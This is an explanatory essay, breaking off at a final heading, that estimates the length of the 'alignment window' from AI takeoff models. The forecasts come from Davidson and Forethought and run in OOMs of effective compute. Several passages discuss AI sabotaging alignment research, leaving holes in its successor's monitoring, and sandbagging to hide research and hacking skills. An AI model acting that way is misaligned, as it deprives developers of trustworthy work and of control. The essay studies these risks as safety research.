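# How long AI stays useful for alignment research and still controllable: what takeoff models imply

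## What is the alignment window, and why ask takeoff models how long it lasts?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, even once the systems are capable enough to get away with pursuing others. Researchers' worst case is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, pursues goals its developers did not intend, and permanently takes control away from humans. Nobody has yet shown how to rule this out. Testing may not settle whether a system is safe, because an unsafe one could also pass. Holden Karnofsky warns in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that sufficiently capable systems might deceive and manipulate the people who test them.

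One proposal is to have AI do much of the research. AI systems already help a little by grading other models' outputs during training, labelling the neurons inside a network, and checking models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a fuller version, automated alignment research, in which AI systems generate ideas, criticise them, run the experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

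The case for the plan is that AI companies will use AI labour to make AI more capable, and alignment research will fall behind if it stays at the pace of human researchers. Carlsmith thinks that the loop in which safe AI helps make the next AI safe has to either outpace or restrain the loop in which better AI helps build better AI. That may be difficult, because automated research will probably speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment, as an unreviewed preprint, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues.

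The obvious problem with the plan is that the proposed researcher is itself the kind of AI system people don't yet know how to trust. It might do bad work that humans can't recognise as bad. It might deliberately sabotage alignment research while working honestly on everything else. Or AI good enough to make real progress on alignment might also be good enough to overpower the people it works for, so they would need to have solved much of alignment before they dared to use it.

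Some people think this last worry is decisive. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say the plan has its steps in the wrong order because people need alignment before they can use AI safely at all. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety nonprofit, held that humanity should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith disagrees, and thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried it. But he accepts that the dispute depends partly on the order in which abilities arrive.

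### The window

The plan depends on a period in which AI is good enough to help and humans can still control it. Carlsmith calls the corresponding range of capability the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI in this range could radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, but has no workable way to disempower humanity given the safeguards in place.

The *alignment window* is the same idea as a length of time, and narrower in subject: the time during which AI is capable enough to do useful alignment research and still controllable by humans. It opens when AI reaches one level of capability, the *opening threshold*, and closes when AI reaches another, the *closing threshold*. Its length is a subtraction:

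length of the window = closing date − opening date

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether there will be an alignment window at all, or whether AI will pass through it too fast for it to matter. He adds in a footnote that AI could become able to disempower humanity before it can help much with safety.

When the window closes depends partly on what people do, since better safeguards would keep a given system under control for longer. It may also differ between developers. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that it treats capability as a single line, when each developer has its own level of AI that it can safely handle. Carlsmith replied that he had knowingly chosen simplicity over detail. But a single line hides uneven abilities. An AI could be very good at breaking into computers but mediocre at judging which experiment to run, and so could become too dangerous to control before it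 was useful for alignment research.

AI can still be useful after the window closes, but people who keep using it for alignment research then depend on its *choosing* not to take over, because their safeguards can no longer stop it. Carlsmith calls this situation the "spicy zone".

### Distance and speed

The length of the window depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how fast AI moves from one to the other. That speed is the subject of research on AI *takeoff*, the transition from AI that automates part of human cognitive work to AI that automates all of it, and beyond. Three works are most relevant here. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), presents an economic model of the transition. The research organisation Forethought published the other two, *Will AI R&D Automation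 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025).

All three rely on *effective compute*, a rough measure of how much goes into making an AI system. It is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as much arithmetic, effective compute doubles even though the hardware hasn't changed. In Davidson's example, one arithmetic operation spent on training AI with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Because the increases are so large, researchers count them in *orders of magnitude*, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so four are a factor of 10,000.

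*Software progress* is all improvement in AI that does not come from more computing power. It includes better algorithms, better data, new training methods, and the tools that developers build around a finished model. Forethought's papers use the term this broadly. Davidson's 2023 model defines software more narrowly, as the efficiency of training algorithms, and leaves out data.

According to Forethought's August paper, the effective compute used in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. The paper assumes that half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power. A *year of AI progress* is the amount of progress made in a year at the recent average rate. About three such years separate GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, and another three separate GPT-3.5 from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

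As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research in January 2028 and can escape human control once it has a hundred times more effective compute, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs). At the recent pace of one OOM a year, the window closes after 24 months, in January 2030. If AI has meanwhile taken over AI research and the pace is six times as fast, the window closes after four months, in May 2028. Suppose instead that AI can escape control with only a tenth of the effective compute it needs to be useful. At the recent pace, it reaches that level in January 2027. The window's length is then minus 12 months, meaning there is no window because AI becomes dangerous a year before it can help.

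The first two cases have the same thresholds and differ only in speed. That difference is the reason to consult takeoff models, which mainly estimate how the speed changes once AI does part or all of the research.

### Before and after full automation

Forethought uses the term *ASARA*, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for AI that fully automates AI research. In the March paper, this means AI that can replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Davidson and Houlden needed a more exact definition for their simulation, because "full automation" could mean one slightly better replacement per researcher or a million far better ones. In the August paper, they define ASARA as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Progress speeds up by much less, because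 the AI systems get in each other's way and have to share the same chips for their experiments.

A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without additional chips. When ASARA makes AI more efficient or more capable, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which find the next improvement sooner. But the easy discoveries come first. If they run out quickly enough, each improvement takes longer than the one before, and the acceleration ends.

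| Model | Start point | End point | What it holds fixed | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020 | AI could readily automate 100% of them | None of the main inputs: software, chips and spending all grow | Median of about 3 years for tasks in the whole economy, 4.3 years for tasks in software and chip research |
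| Forethought, March 2025 (Eth and Davidson) | ASARA exists | No set level; the question is whether progress then speeds up or slows down | The stock of chips | A software intelligence explosion is plausible, and could bring dramatically better AI within months |
| Forethought, August 2025 (Davidson and Houlden) | A developer deploys ASARA internally | Software reaches its "effective limits", 6 to 16 OOMs further on | Computing power; also no pauses for safety | About a 60% chance of 3 or more years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% for 10 or more |

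In the first row, "readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they treated it as a priority. The 3 years are the middle of a wide range. Davidson's simulations give a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

The last row is also easy to misread. Three years of AI progress normally come from both better software and growing computing power. The August simulation holds computing power constant, so achieving the same progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

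Davidson's 2023 model mostly covers the time before full automation, and the August 2025 model covers the time after it. A window that opens when AI can do a fifth of AI research, and closes some way past the point where AI does all of it, would need both. (Davidson did guess in 2023 that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, but he says that this was not his main focus.)

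The two models don't fit together exactly. The 2023 model's endpoint, AI that can do every task in software and chip research, is not quite the same as the August simulation's starting point of 30 fast copies per researcher. Chips also improve and multiply throughout the 2023 model, while the August simulation holds them fixed. Even if the models did line up, adding their medians would not give the median for the whole period. Davidson and Houlden did run a variant that climbs gradually from the AI of 2025 to ASARA, but they assumed that the climb takes five years, so the variant can't be used to estimate its length.

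### Capability forecasts read as a window

Davidson, Eth and Houlden forecast AI capabilities. They did not try to forecast when AI becomes useful for alignment research or when humans lose control of it, so using their results to estimate the length of an alignment window requires assumptions they did not make.

The start and end points show this. Davidson calls his choice of 20% as the starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a few one-off successes such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. Usefulness to alignment researchers played no part in the choice. At the other end, he says his framework cannot predict when AI becomes aware of its own situation or superhuman at persuasion and deception, though he finds it plausible that these abilities go along with things it can predict.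 Knowing when they arrive would help most in deciding where the window closes. He believes that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, but this is his own judgement rather than a result of the simulation. The August 2025 model gives even less information here, because it represents AI's capabilities as a single number for how good AI is at AI research.

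In his post on the 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also stresses that he is measuring what AI could do, rather than what people actually use it for. In the economy as a whole, he expects use to lag well behind ability, with perhaps ten years between AI doing 20% of tasks and AI doing more than 95%, if the AI is aligned. Within AI research, he expects use to follow ability fairly closely. This makes it somewhat safer to apply his numbers to alignment research, since alignment researchers at AI companies could presumably adopt new systems about as quickly as their colleagues do.

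All three works describe a world in which developers do little to slow down. Davidson does not account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe, and Eth and Davidson mostly describe what happens "by default", with companies pursuing their own short-term interests. Davidson and Houlden go further and assume no pause for humans to understand what is going on or check that it is safe. A developer that did pause would have a longer window than these models imply, even if both thresholds stayed the same.

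## At what level of automation does the window open, and at what level does it close?

Measuring the window with a takeoff model requires choosing the level of AI at which the window opens and the level at which it closes. Reasonable people could choose levels that are years apart or levels that coincide.

### When does AI become useful enough?

The lowest candidate for the opening threshold is AI that can automate 20% of the tasks in AI research. The main reason to use it is that Davidson's 2023 model measures from that point, but it also corresponds to a modest speedup. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work and at least matches the output of the people who used to do it. Those people can then put all their time into the other four fifths, so research goes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast. If AI does far more of its fifth than people did, the speedup is larger, but the tasks that still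 need humans limit it. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, the limit is 1.25 cubed, or about 1.95 times. With half of the tasks automated, the speedup ranges from 2 to 8 times, and with three quarters, from 4 to 64 times.

At the 20% mark, alignment researchers would work at most about twice as fast, assuming their tasks are as easy to automate as everyone else's. The percentage also doesn't show which tasks AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most of them worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. The first fifth of alignment research to be automated could similarly be fixing bugs and cleaning data. Davidson's definition of "readily" also allows organisations a year to make the change,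 so AI might cross the threshold up to a year before anyone works differently. That delay could use up most of a short window, though it would hardly matter in one that lasts a decade.

Automated coding is a more natural place to start, because much alignment research consists of neural network experiments, which somebody has to program. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls a system a "3x AI" if it is as useful to an AI company as making its employees work three times faster. He guessed that such an AI would feel like a fairly junior engineer, extremely knowledgeable and persistent but sometimes very stupid. On his assumptions, it would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.6 times as fast, because software accounts for just two fifths of progress and a shortage of computing power would cancel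 a quarter of the extra speed (2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6).

If the same tripling applied to alignment research, this would be a very good time to do it, because researchers would be three times as productive while the AI they had to keep up with improved only 1.6 times as fast. But Greenblatt expects his numbers to carry over only to digital research that is as measurable as AI research and for which developers have optimised their AI just as hard. Alignment research is mostly digital, but it is doubtful that it meets the other two conditions.

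The highest of the three candidates is ASARA, AI that fully automates AI research. At that level, a shortage of human researchers no longer limits the work, and a developer could assign an enormous AI workforce to alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith aims for something similar, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which would itself qualify, and that it is probably much easier.

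ASARA could fall short of an alignment MVP, though. Each copy is only as capable as the researcher it replaces, and Forethought expects the *best* human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. The definition of ASARA covers AI research in general and doesn't mention safety. Waiting for ASARA would also mean going without any help from earlier systems and starting in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith thinks that doing alignment research frantically at that point would be extremely dangerous, even for a developer whose automated researchers work as intended.

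### When do humans lose control?

A cautious planner would assume the window closes when AI research is fully automated, because the software intelligence explosion that Forethought's March 2025 paper considers plausible could begin then. Humans may also be unable to follow the AI systems' research at that point. Lermen argues in the research talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that oversight breaks down at scale, so an alignment failure could become impossible to undo.

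The argument against closing the window at full automation is that an AI able to do all AI research may still be unable to escape. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. He thinks human supervision could in principle remain important even when the AI researchers are significantly superhuman. If so, closing the window at full automation would exclude the period when alignment labour is most plentiful.

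The closing threshold that best fits the definition of the window is the first AI that could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place. This threshold depends on abilities such as superhuman deception, which Davidson's framework can't predict. But he guesses that AI will be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. He also thinks it will very likely have that power by the time it can do 100%. These guesses place the closing threshold near the top of his scale.

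That scale covers the whole economy, and Davidson expects AI research to be more automated than the economy overall. By the time AI can do 85% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be able to do nearly all of AI research. If we accept his guesses, full automation of AI research is a tolerable proxy for the ability to disempower humanity, though that ability could arrive earlier or later.

The latest candidate for the window's closing point is far superhuman AI, which greatly outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. The window would stay open that long only if safeguards improved enough for humans to keep control of systems far more capable than themselves. Carlsmith gives this possibility limited support, since he expects a superintelligence to be much easier to contain if people only scan its internals and never ask it to do anything. But an AI kept this way does no alignment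 research, so containing it would add little to a window defined by usefulness.

### Safeguards move the closing threshold

The upper end of Carlsmith's "sweet spot" depends on "our countermeasures" as well as on what AI can do. So two developers with identical models could be on different sides of the closing threshold if one has good computer security and monitors everything its AI does and the other doesn't.

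He separates two ways of staying safe: shaping what an AI wants ("motivation control") and limiting what it can do ("option control"). The sweet spot depends on option control, at least for AI whose motives people can't yet verify. In alignment research, option control also has to cover any options the research itself creates. For example, an AI that designs the monitoring system for its successor could leave a hole in it.

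AI can also help with computer security and monitoring, so a developer could use it during the window to keep the window open longer. How much longer depends on the speed of AI progress. Suppose better safeguards allow a developer to control AI with three times as much effective compute, which is about half an order of magnitude (OOM). The window would then close six months later at the recent pace of one OOM a year, but only one month later at six times that pace. This is partly why Carlsmith considers the sweet spot an especially important place to slow down.

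### Does one scale of capability serve for both thresholds?

So far the two thresholds have been points on a single scale. Davidson's model makes the same simplification, and he notes that it makes his takeoff faster, because AI with uneven abilities might automate the first 20% of tasks long before the last. The simplification is a bigger problem for the alignment window because it fixes the order in which abilities arrive.

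Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, such as plenty of training data, answers that are easier to check than to find, and mistakes that do little harm. Alignment research compares poorly on all of these. Carlsmith describes a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Parts of it are unusually hard to check, and relying on a bad result could be disastrous. This suggests that AI will automate capabilities research first.

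How far alignment research will lag behind depends on the kind of research. AI may do well early on work that aims to improve a measurable score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters the user. *Takes on automating alignment* cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which models worked on training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. The models repeatedly tried to raise a score and outperformed human researchers. The post suggests that humans would probably have won if they had run as many experiments, but running more experiments is one of the advantages of using AI.

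Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science. People have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of this in fields like physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as working out whether an alignment proposal would succeed when nobody can test it yet. People can check such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they are not very good at settling disagreements that way. Carlsmith quotes a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, that the effective altruism community spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Yudkowsky says that dispute was between two honest humans, whereas an AI might not be honest.

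The lag could be smaller for several reasons. Companies want AI that can design products and cure cancer. Those tasks also involve judging work that has no simple score, so companies have a strong incentive to find a general way to check such work. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith already found 2025 models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He also hopes AI can automate experimental alignment research first, and that the results will improve methods for checking conceptual work. But he concedes that a general solution to the checking problem might arrive too late, well into an intelligence explosion.

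Other work leaves the order open. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that it matters greatly which areas of machine learning research AI automates first, and discusses the claim that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do. In the comments, the author agrees that AI may be useful sooner in areas where many mediocre attempts are worth having. These include testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how to prevent harm from AI that may be misaligned (AI control). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes metrics to find out.

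Carlsmith thinks AI is unlikely to gain all the skills needed for takeover before it gains the skills useful for alignment research. He expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Davidson's reason for optimism is that developers train AI to do economically valuable work and, except for military uses, mostly don't train it to take over the world.

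Carlsmith's argument implies that AI will be able to do alignment research by the time it can take over, but not how long before. The two abilities could arrive in the same month. The order could also reverse, since an AI could seize control with a narrow set of skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and work out how to align its successors afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks the two sets of skills are hard to separate, because an AI alignment researcher has to understand human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways in which AI can go wrong. Carlsmith agrees that these subjects are dangerous, but current models were already trained on internet text about them, and he thinks the additional risk is worth taking.

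One response is to try to change the order on purpose. According to a critic's account in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, Greenblatt and Stastny think that to be good at alignment research, AI must be broadly aligned and skilled at both AI research and messy conceptual problems. They consider it safer to hand the research to less capable models, so they suggest improving these skills early while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. This would lower the opening threshold and leave the closing threshold roughly where it is. The critic thinks this is a bad idea, and even its proponents acknowledge the trade-off that some of the training could also make AI more capable in general.

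### Two hard cases

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, uses the term "superhuman coder" for a model that programs as well as the best engineers but has poor judgement about which experiments are worth running. According to Forethought, the forecast estimates that such a model would make software progress about five times as fast, while a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the judgement, would make it 417 times as fast. These estimates are speculative, but they imply that most of the speedup comes from judgement.

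The superhuman coder partly opens the window for alignment research. It can build and run any experiment that a person can specify. If such work takes up 60% of an alignment researcher's week (an invented figure), the researcher becomes at least 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast. A much wider choice of experiments could raise that figure, but someone still has to decide which to run and what the results mean, and conceptual research barely speeds up. It seems right to say that the superhuman coder has crossed the threshold of automated coding, and to reserve the higher thresholds for AI with better judgement.

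Forethought says in its August 2025 paper, however, that ASARA is probably closer to the superhuman coder, which lags behind top humans in research taste, than to the superhuman researcher. So the simulation may start with AI that can advance capabilities through sheer quantity of work but can't be trusted with the hardest alignment questions. Even if ASARA is used as the opening threshold, the window for conceptual alignment research may open later.

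In the second case, a model is able to do excellent alignment research but deliberately does worse, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The window is open if measured by the model's ability, but its developers get only mediocre work. They might conclude that AI isn't good enough yet and train a more capable model, which would bring them closer to the point where the window closes without getting them better research. A model that hides its skill at research could also hide its skill at hacking, and its developers would then believe they were still in control after they had lost it.

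Carlsmith treats a model as having an unused ability, rather than lacking it, if a different prompt or a small amount of extra training would get it to do the work. The alignment window depends on when humans can obtain good research and recognise it as good. That can be long after a model first has the ability, even if the model is fully willing, because developers may lack the training data or not make the effort.

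He thinks people might get useful research even from a model that is working against them. They would have to check its output well enough to catch sabotage, and prevent it from holding back effort, escaping or manipulating people. He writes that relying on such a model should scare us and should be temporary at most. He is more hopeful here about experimental research than conceptual research, and uses Einstein as an example. Einstein could easily have kept his best ideas to himself, but it is much less clear that he could have led all of physics to believe a false theory while other physicists were on the lookout and free to run experiments. Experiments therefore offer some protection against sabotage but very little against withheld effort.

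### Which interval measures which window?

The models provide two intervals. The *partial-to-full interval* is Davidson's time from AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research to AI that could automate all of them. The *post-ASARA interval* is the time in Forethought's August 2025 simulation from the deployment of ASARA to a chosen amount of further progress, which depends on how much progress the user thinks makes AI far superhuman. The grid adds the two intervals in places, although the end of Davidson's only roughly matches the start of Forethought's.

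| Opening threshold | Closes at full automation of AI research | Closes at the first AI that could disempower humanity despite safeguards | Closes at far superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks | Partial-to-full interval | No direct measure; partial-to-full interval as a stand-in, longer with strong safeguards and shorter if dangerous skills come early | Partial-to-full interval plus post-ASARA interval |
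| Automated coding | Whatever remains of the partial-to-full interval once AI can code; the model doesn't mark that point | No direct measure; the remainder of the partial-to-full interval as a stand-in, with the same uncertainty about safeguards and dangerous skills | Remainder of the partial-to-full interval plus post-ASARA interval; only the post-ASARA interval if the coder already counts as ASARA |
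| ASARA | Zero, because the thresholds coincide | No direct measure; negative if AI can escape control before ASARA, otherwise some part of the post-ASARA interval | Post-ASARA interval |

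## How long does the compute-centric model put between partial and full automation of AI research?

In Davidson's 2023 simulations, the median time from partial to full automation of software and chip research is 4.3 years, and 80% of the simulations fall between 1.6 and 14.6 years. The median is probably too long, because software has improved much faster than Davidson assumed. Correcting for that alone might reduce it to between two and three years.

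The estimate is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is what Davidson calls the *effective FLOP gap*: how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of computer arithmetic.) The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run. Three quantities multiply together to give it:

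effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

These factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson's simulation, the *Full Takeoff Model*, calculates how each factor grows as AI takes over more of the research.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Nobody can measure the gap directly, so he lists eight indirect considerations in the first part of his full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, and weights each from 1 to 5.

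| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Lowers that limit to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | About 5 | 4 |
| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Improvement with scale within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
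| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
| Some tasks need much longer practice problems | More than 5 | 2 |

The upper limit of 9 OOMs comes from two guesses. Davidson thought that AI able to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24, roughly 12 OOMs less. But the AI of 2022 was far from able to do a fifth of all cognitive work, so he guessed that training AI at that level would take at least 10^27.

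Evidence from language models suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them. He also used an extrapolation of language models' test scores, in which models reach 90% on the easiest tests about 4 OOMs before they do on the hardest. He expected a wider gap between the easiest and hardest tasks in paid work, because paid work varies more than the tests do.

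Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If that relationship held, a tenfold increase would add 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Training a model ten times as large takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power, so the gap would be only 1 to 2 OOMs. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI that is weak overall may therefore automate many tasks early, which would widen the gap.

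The practical barriers narrow the gap again. Using AI for part of a job often means reorganising the rest of the job around it, which may not be worthwhile until AI can do nearly the whole job. AI would then reach the 20% and 100% marks close together.

The result also depends on how hard full automation is. Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if full automation takes only 10^30 operations, and rises to 5 or 6 if it takes 10^38 or more. The estimate of 4 OOMs is therefore best read as the middle of a wide range.

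### Crossing the gap with human effort alone

Davidson first works out how long it would take to get from AI that could automate part of AI research to AI that could automate all of it, if AI never helped with research. He assumes that governments and companies at some point realize how much AI could be worth, and that investment then grows about as fast as physical and human limits allow.

Spending on chips would double about every three years. He bases this on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the time needed to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War. Developers could also put a growing share of the world's chips into a single training run. He assumes this share would roughly double each year (a continuous growth rate of about 75%) until it reaches a ceiling of perhaps a tenth of the world's computing power.

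For chip efficiency, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar. But that spending has built up over decades, so a larger annual budget takes a long time to increase the total by much. Computing power per dollar therefore keeps doubling only about every three years at first, then doubles faster later.

The software estimate rests on the weakest data. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. Compared with the growth of research spending, that implies about 2.5 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. Davidson cut this to 1.25, following Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She argued that researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would make slower progress towards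 something nobody had ever built. At 1.25, software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years before the "wake up" and every 2.2 years after it.

After the "wake up", the continuous growth rates are about 22% a year for spending on chips, 75% for the share going to one training run, 23% for chip efficiency and 31% for software. They add up to about 150% a year. Dividing by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) converts this to roughly 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share reaches its ceiling, the pace falls to about 0.4. Over a gap of 4 OOMs, the pace averages about 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing the gap takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

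A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two or three years, because developers could cross half of it by concentrating chips they could already get. Many of the very short takeoffs in Davidson's results arise this way. One company might buy most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, train a model with a hundred times the compute anyone had used before, and cross a small gap in a single step.

### What partial automation adds

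The Full Takeoff Model divides research into many tasks. AI takes over a task once the largest training run is big enough to produce AI that can do it and there are enough chips to replace the people doing it. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks with a training run of 10^32 operations and 100% with one of 10^36. At each time step, the simulation calculates how many tasks AI can do and how much research people and AI get done together, then uses the result to set the growth of software, chips and spending for the next step.

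In the simplest version of the calculation, which leaves out bottlenecks,

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. When f is 0, only people count, and when f is 1, only AI does. In between, the growth rate of research input is (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C.

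Davidson assumes that human input to software research grows by 25% a year and effective compute by about 100%. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, it adds f × 100% to research growth, which matches the 25% from human input when f is a quarter. Bottlenecks from the tasks that still need people raise this threshold, and he suggests about 35% as more realistic. So when AI can do 20% of tasks, the point where the window may open, hiring still adds more to research growth than AI does.

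After that, AI's contribution grows in two ways. Bigger training runs produce AI that can do more kinds of task, and better software and chips let developers run more copies on each task. Both speed up research, which leads to even bigger training runs and makes copies cheaper to run.

AI's help shortens the crossing by more than the difference between the headline numbers. The full model treats human investment more carefully than the simple calculation does and includes more delays, which lengthens the crossing from 8 years to about 12. AI's help then shortens it to about 5.

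### From one scenario to ten thousand

The 5 years come from a single run with Davidson's best guess for every parameter. He then ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This removed many cases with a large gap and an easily reached endpoint, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs and the median crossing time to about 4 years. The median time fell further, to about 3 years, because in some simulations research was easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

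All of those figures are for tasks in the economy as a whole. For the alignment window, the figures for software and chip research are more relevant:

| Percentile | Whole economy, years | Software and chip research, years | Research, if full automation is easier to reach, years | Davidson's own beliefs for research, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
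| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 9.1 | 25 |

The simulated figures leave out any run in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100.

In the model, research takes longer than the whole economy to go from 20% to 100% automation, even though research is assumed to be easier to automate. This is because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when people are still doing most of the work and progress is slow. By the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already be able to do 40% of research tasks. Research also reaches 100% sooner, but progress is so fast by then that this shortens the total only slightly. The extra time therefore comes while AI is still fairly weak.

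For the fourth column, Davidson lowered the median effective compute needed for full automation from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31. This moved the median date of full automation across the economy from 2043 to late 2033 and shortened the economy's median crossing from 2.9 years to 1.7. But the median crossing for research only fell from 4.3 years to 3.7, and its 10th percentile hardly changed. Someone who expects full automation much sooner than Davidson did in 2023 therefore has little reason to expect a very long window, but the typical window for research is only slightly shorter.

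### Where the time goes

In the median simulation, the doubling time for software is 2.9 years a decade before AI can automate the whole economy. It is still 2.4 years with five years left, but falls to 1.2 years with two years left and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, with one year left. The doubling time for chip efficiency falls similarly, from 3.1 years to 0.3.

Progress is fast at the end because the AI workforce is so large. Davidson gives an example in which 20,000 researchers double software efficiency in two years, using 40,000 years of labour. He supposes that by the time AI can do everything, a doubling is a hundred times harder and takes 4 million years of labour. But a developer with enough compute to train such an AI could also run about 100 million copies on software research. They would finish the work in about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month.

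A simplified calculation shows how this divides up the window. Suppose the gap is 4 OOMs, people alone cross 0.4 OOMs a year, and each OOM allows AI to do another fifth of all tasks. Suppose also that AI speeds up progress only by freeing people to work on the remaining tasks, so that progress is twice as fast when half the tasks are automated. The crossing would then take four years instead of the ten it would take without AI's help. This 2.5-fold speedup happens to match the one Davidson reports from his simulations.

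| Share of research tasks AI can do | Time spent in this range |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 21 months |
| 40% to 60% | 15 months |
| 60% to 80% | 9 months |
| 80% to 100% | 3 months |

Three of the four years pass before AI can do 60% of the work. Opening the window at 40% rather than 20% shortens it by 21 months, while closing it at 80% rather than 100% shortens it by only three. In the full text, Davidson puts the danger point at probably more than 70% of cognitive tasks, and closing the window at 70% of research tasks would shorten it by about seven months.

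So the length of the window in calendar time depends much more on when AI becomes useful for alignment research than on exactly when it becomes uncontrollable. This leaves little time to use AI for the kinds of alignment research it is likely to automate late. If AI can't help much with conceptual work until it can do 80% of AI research, the window for that work lasts three months in this example, even though going from partial to full automation takes four years.

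### Which assumptions matter most

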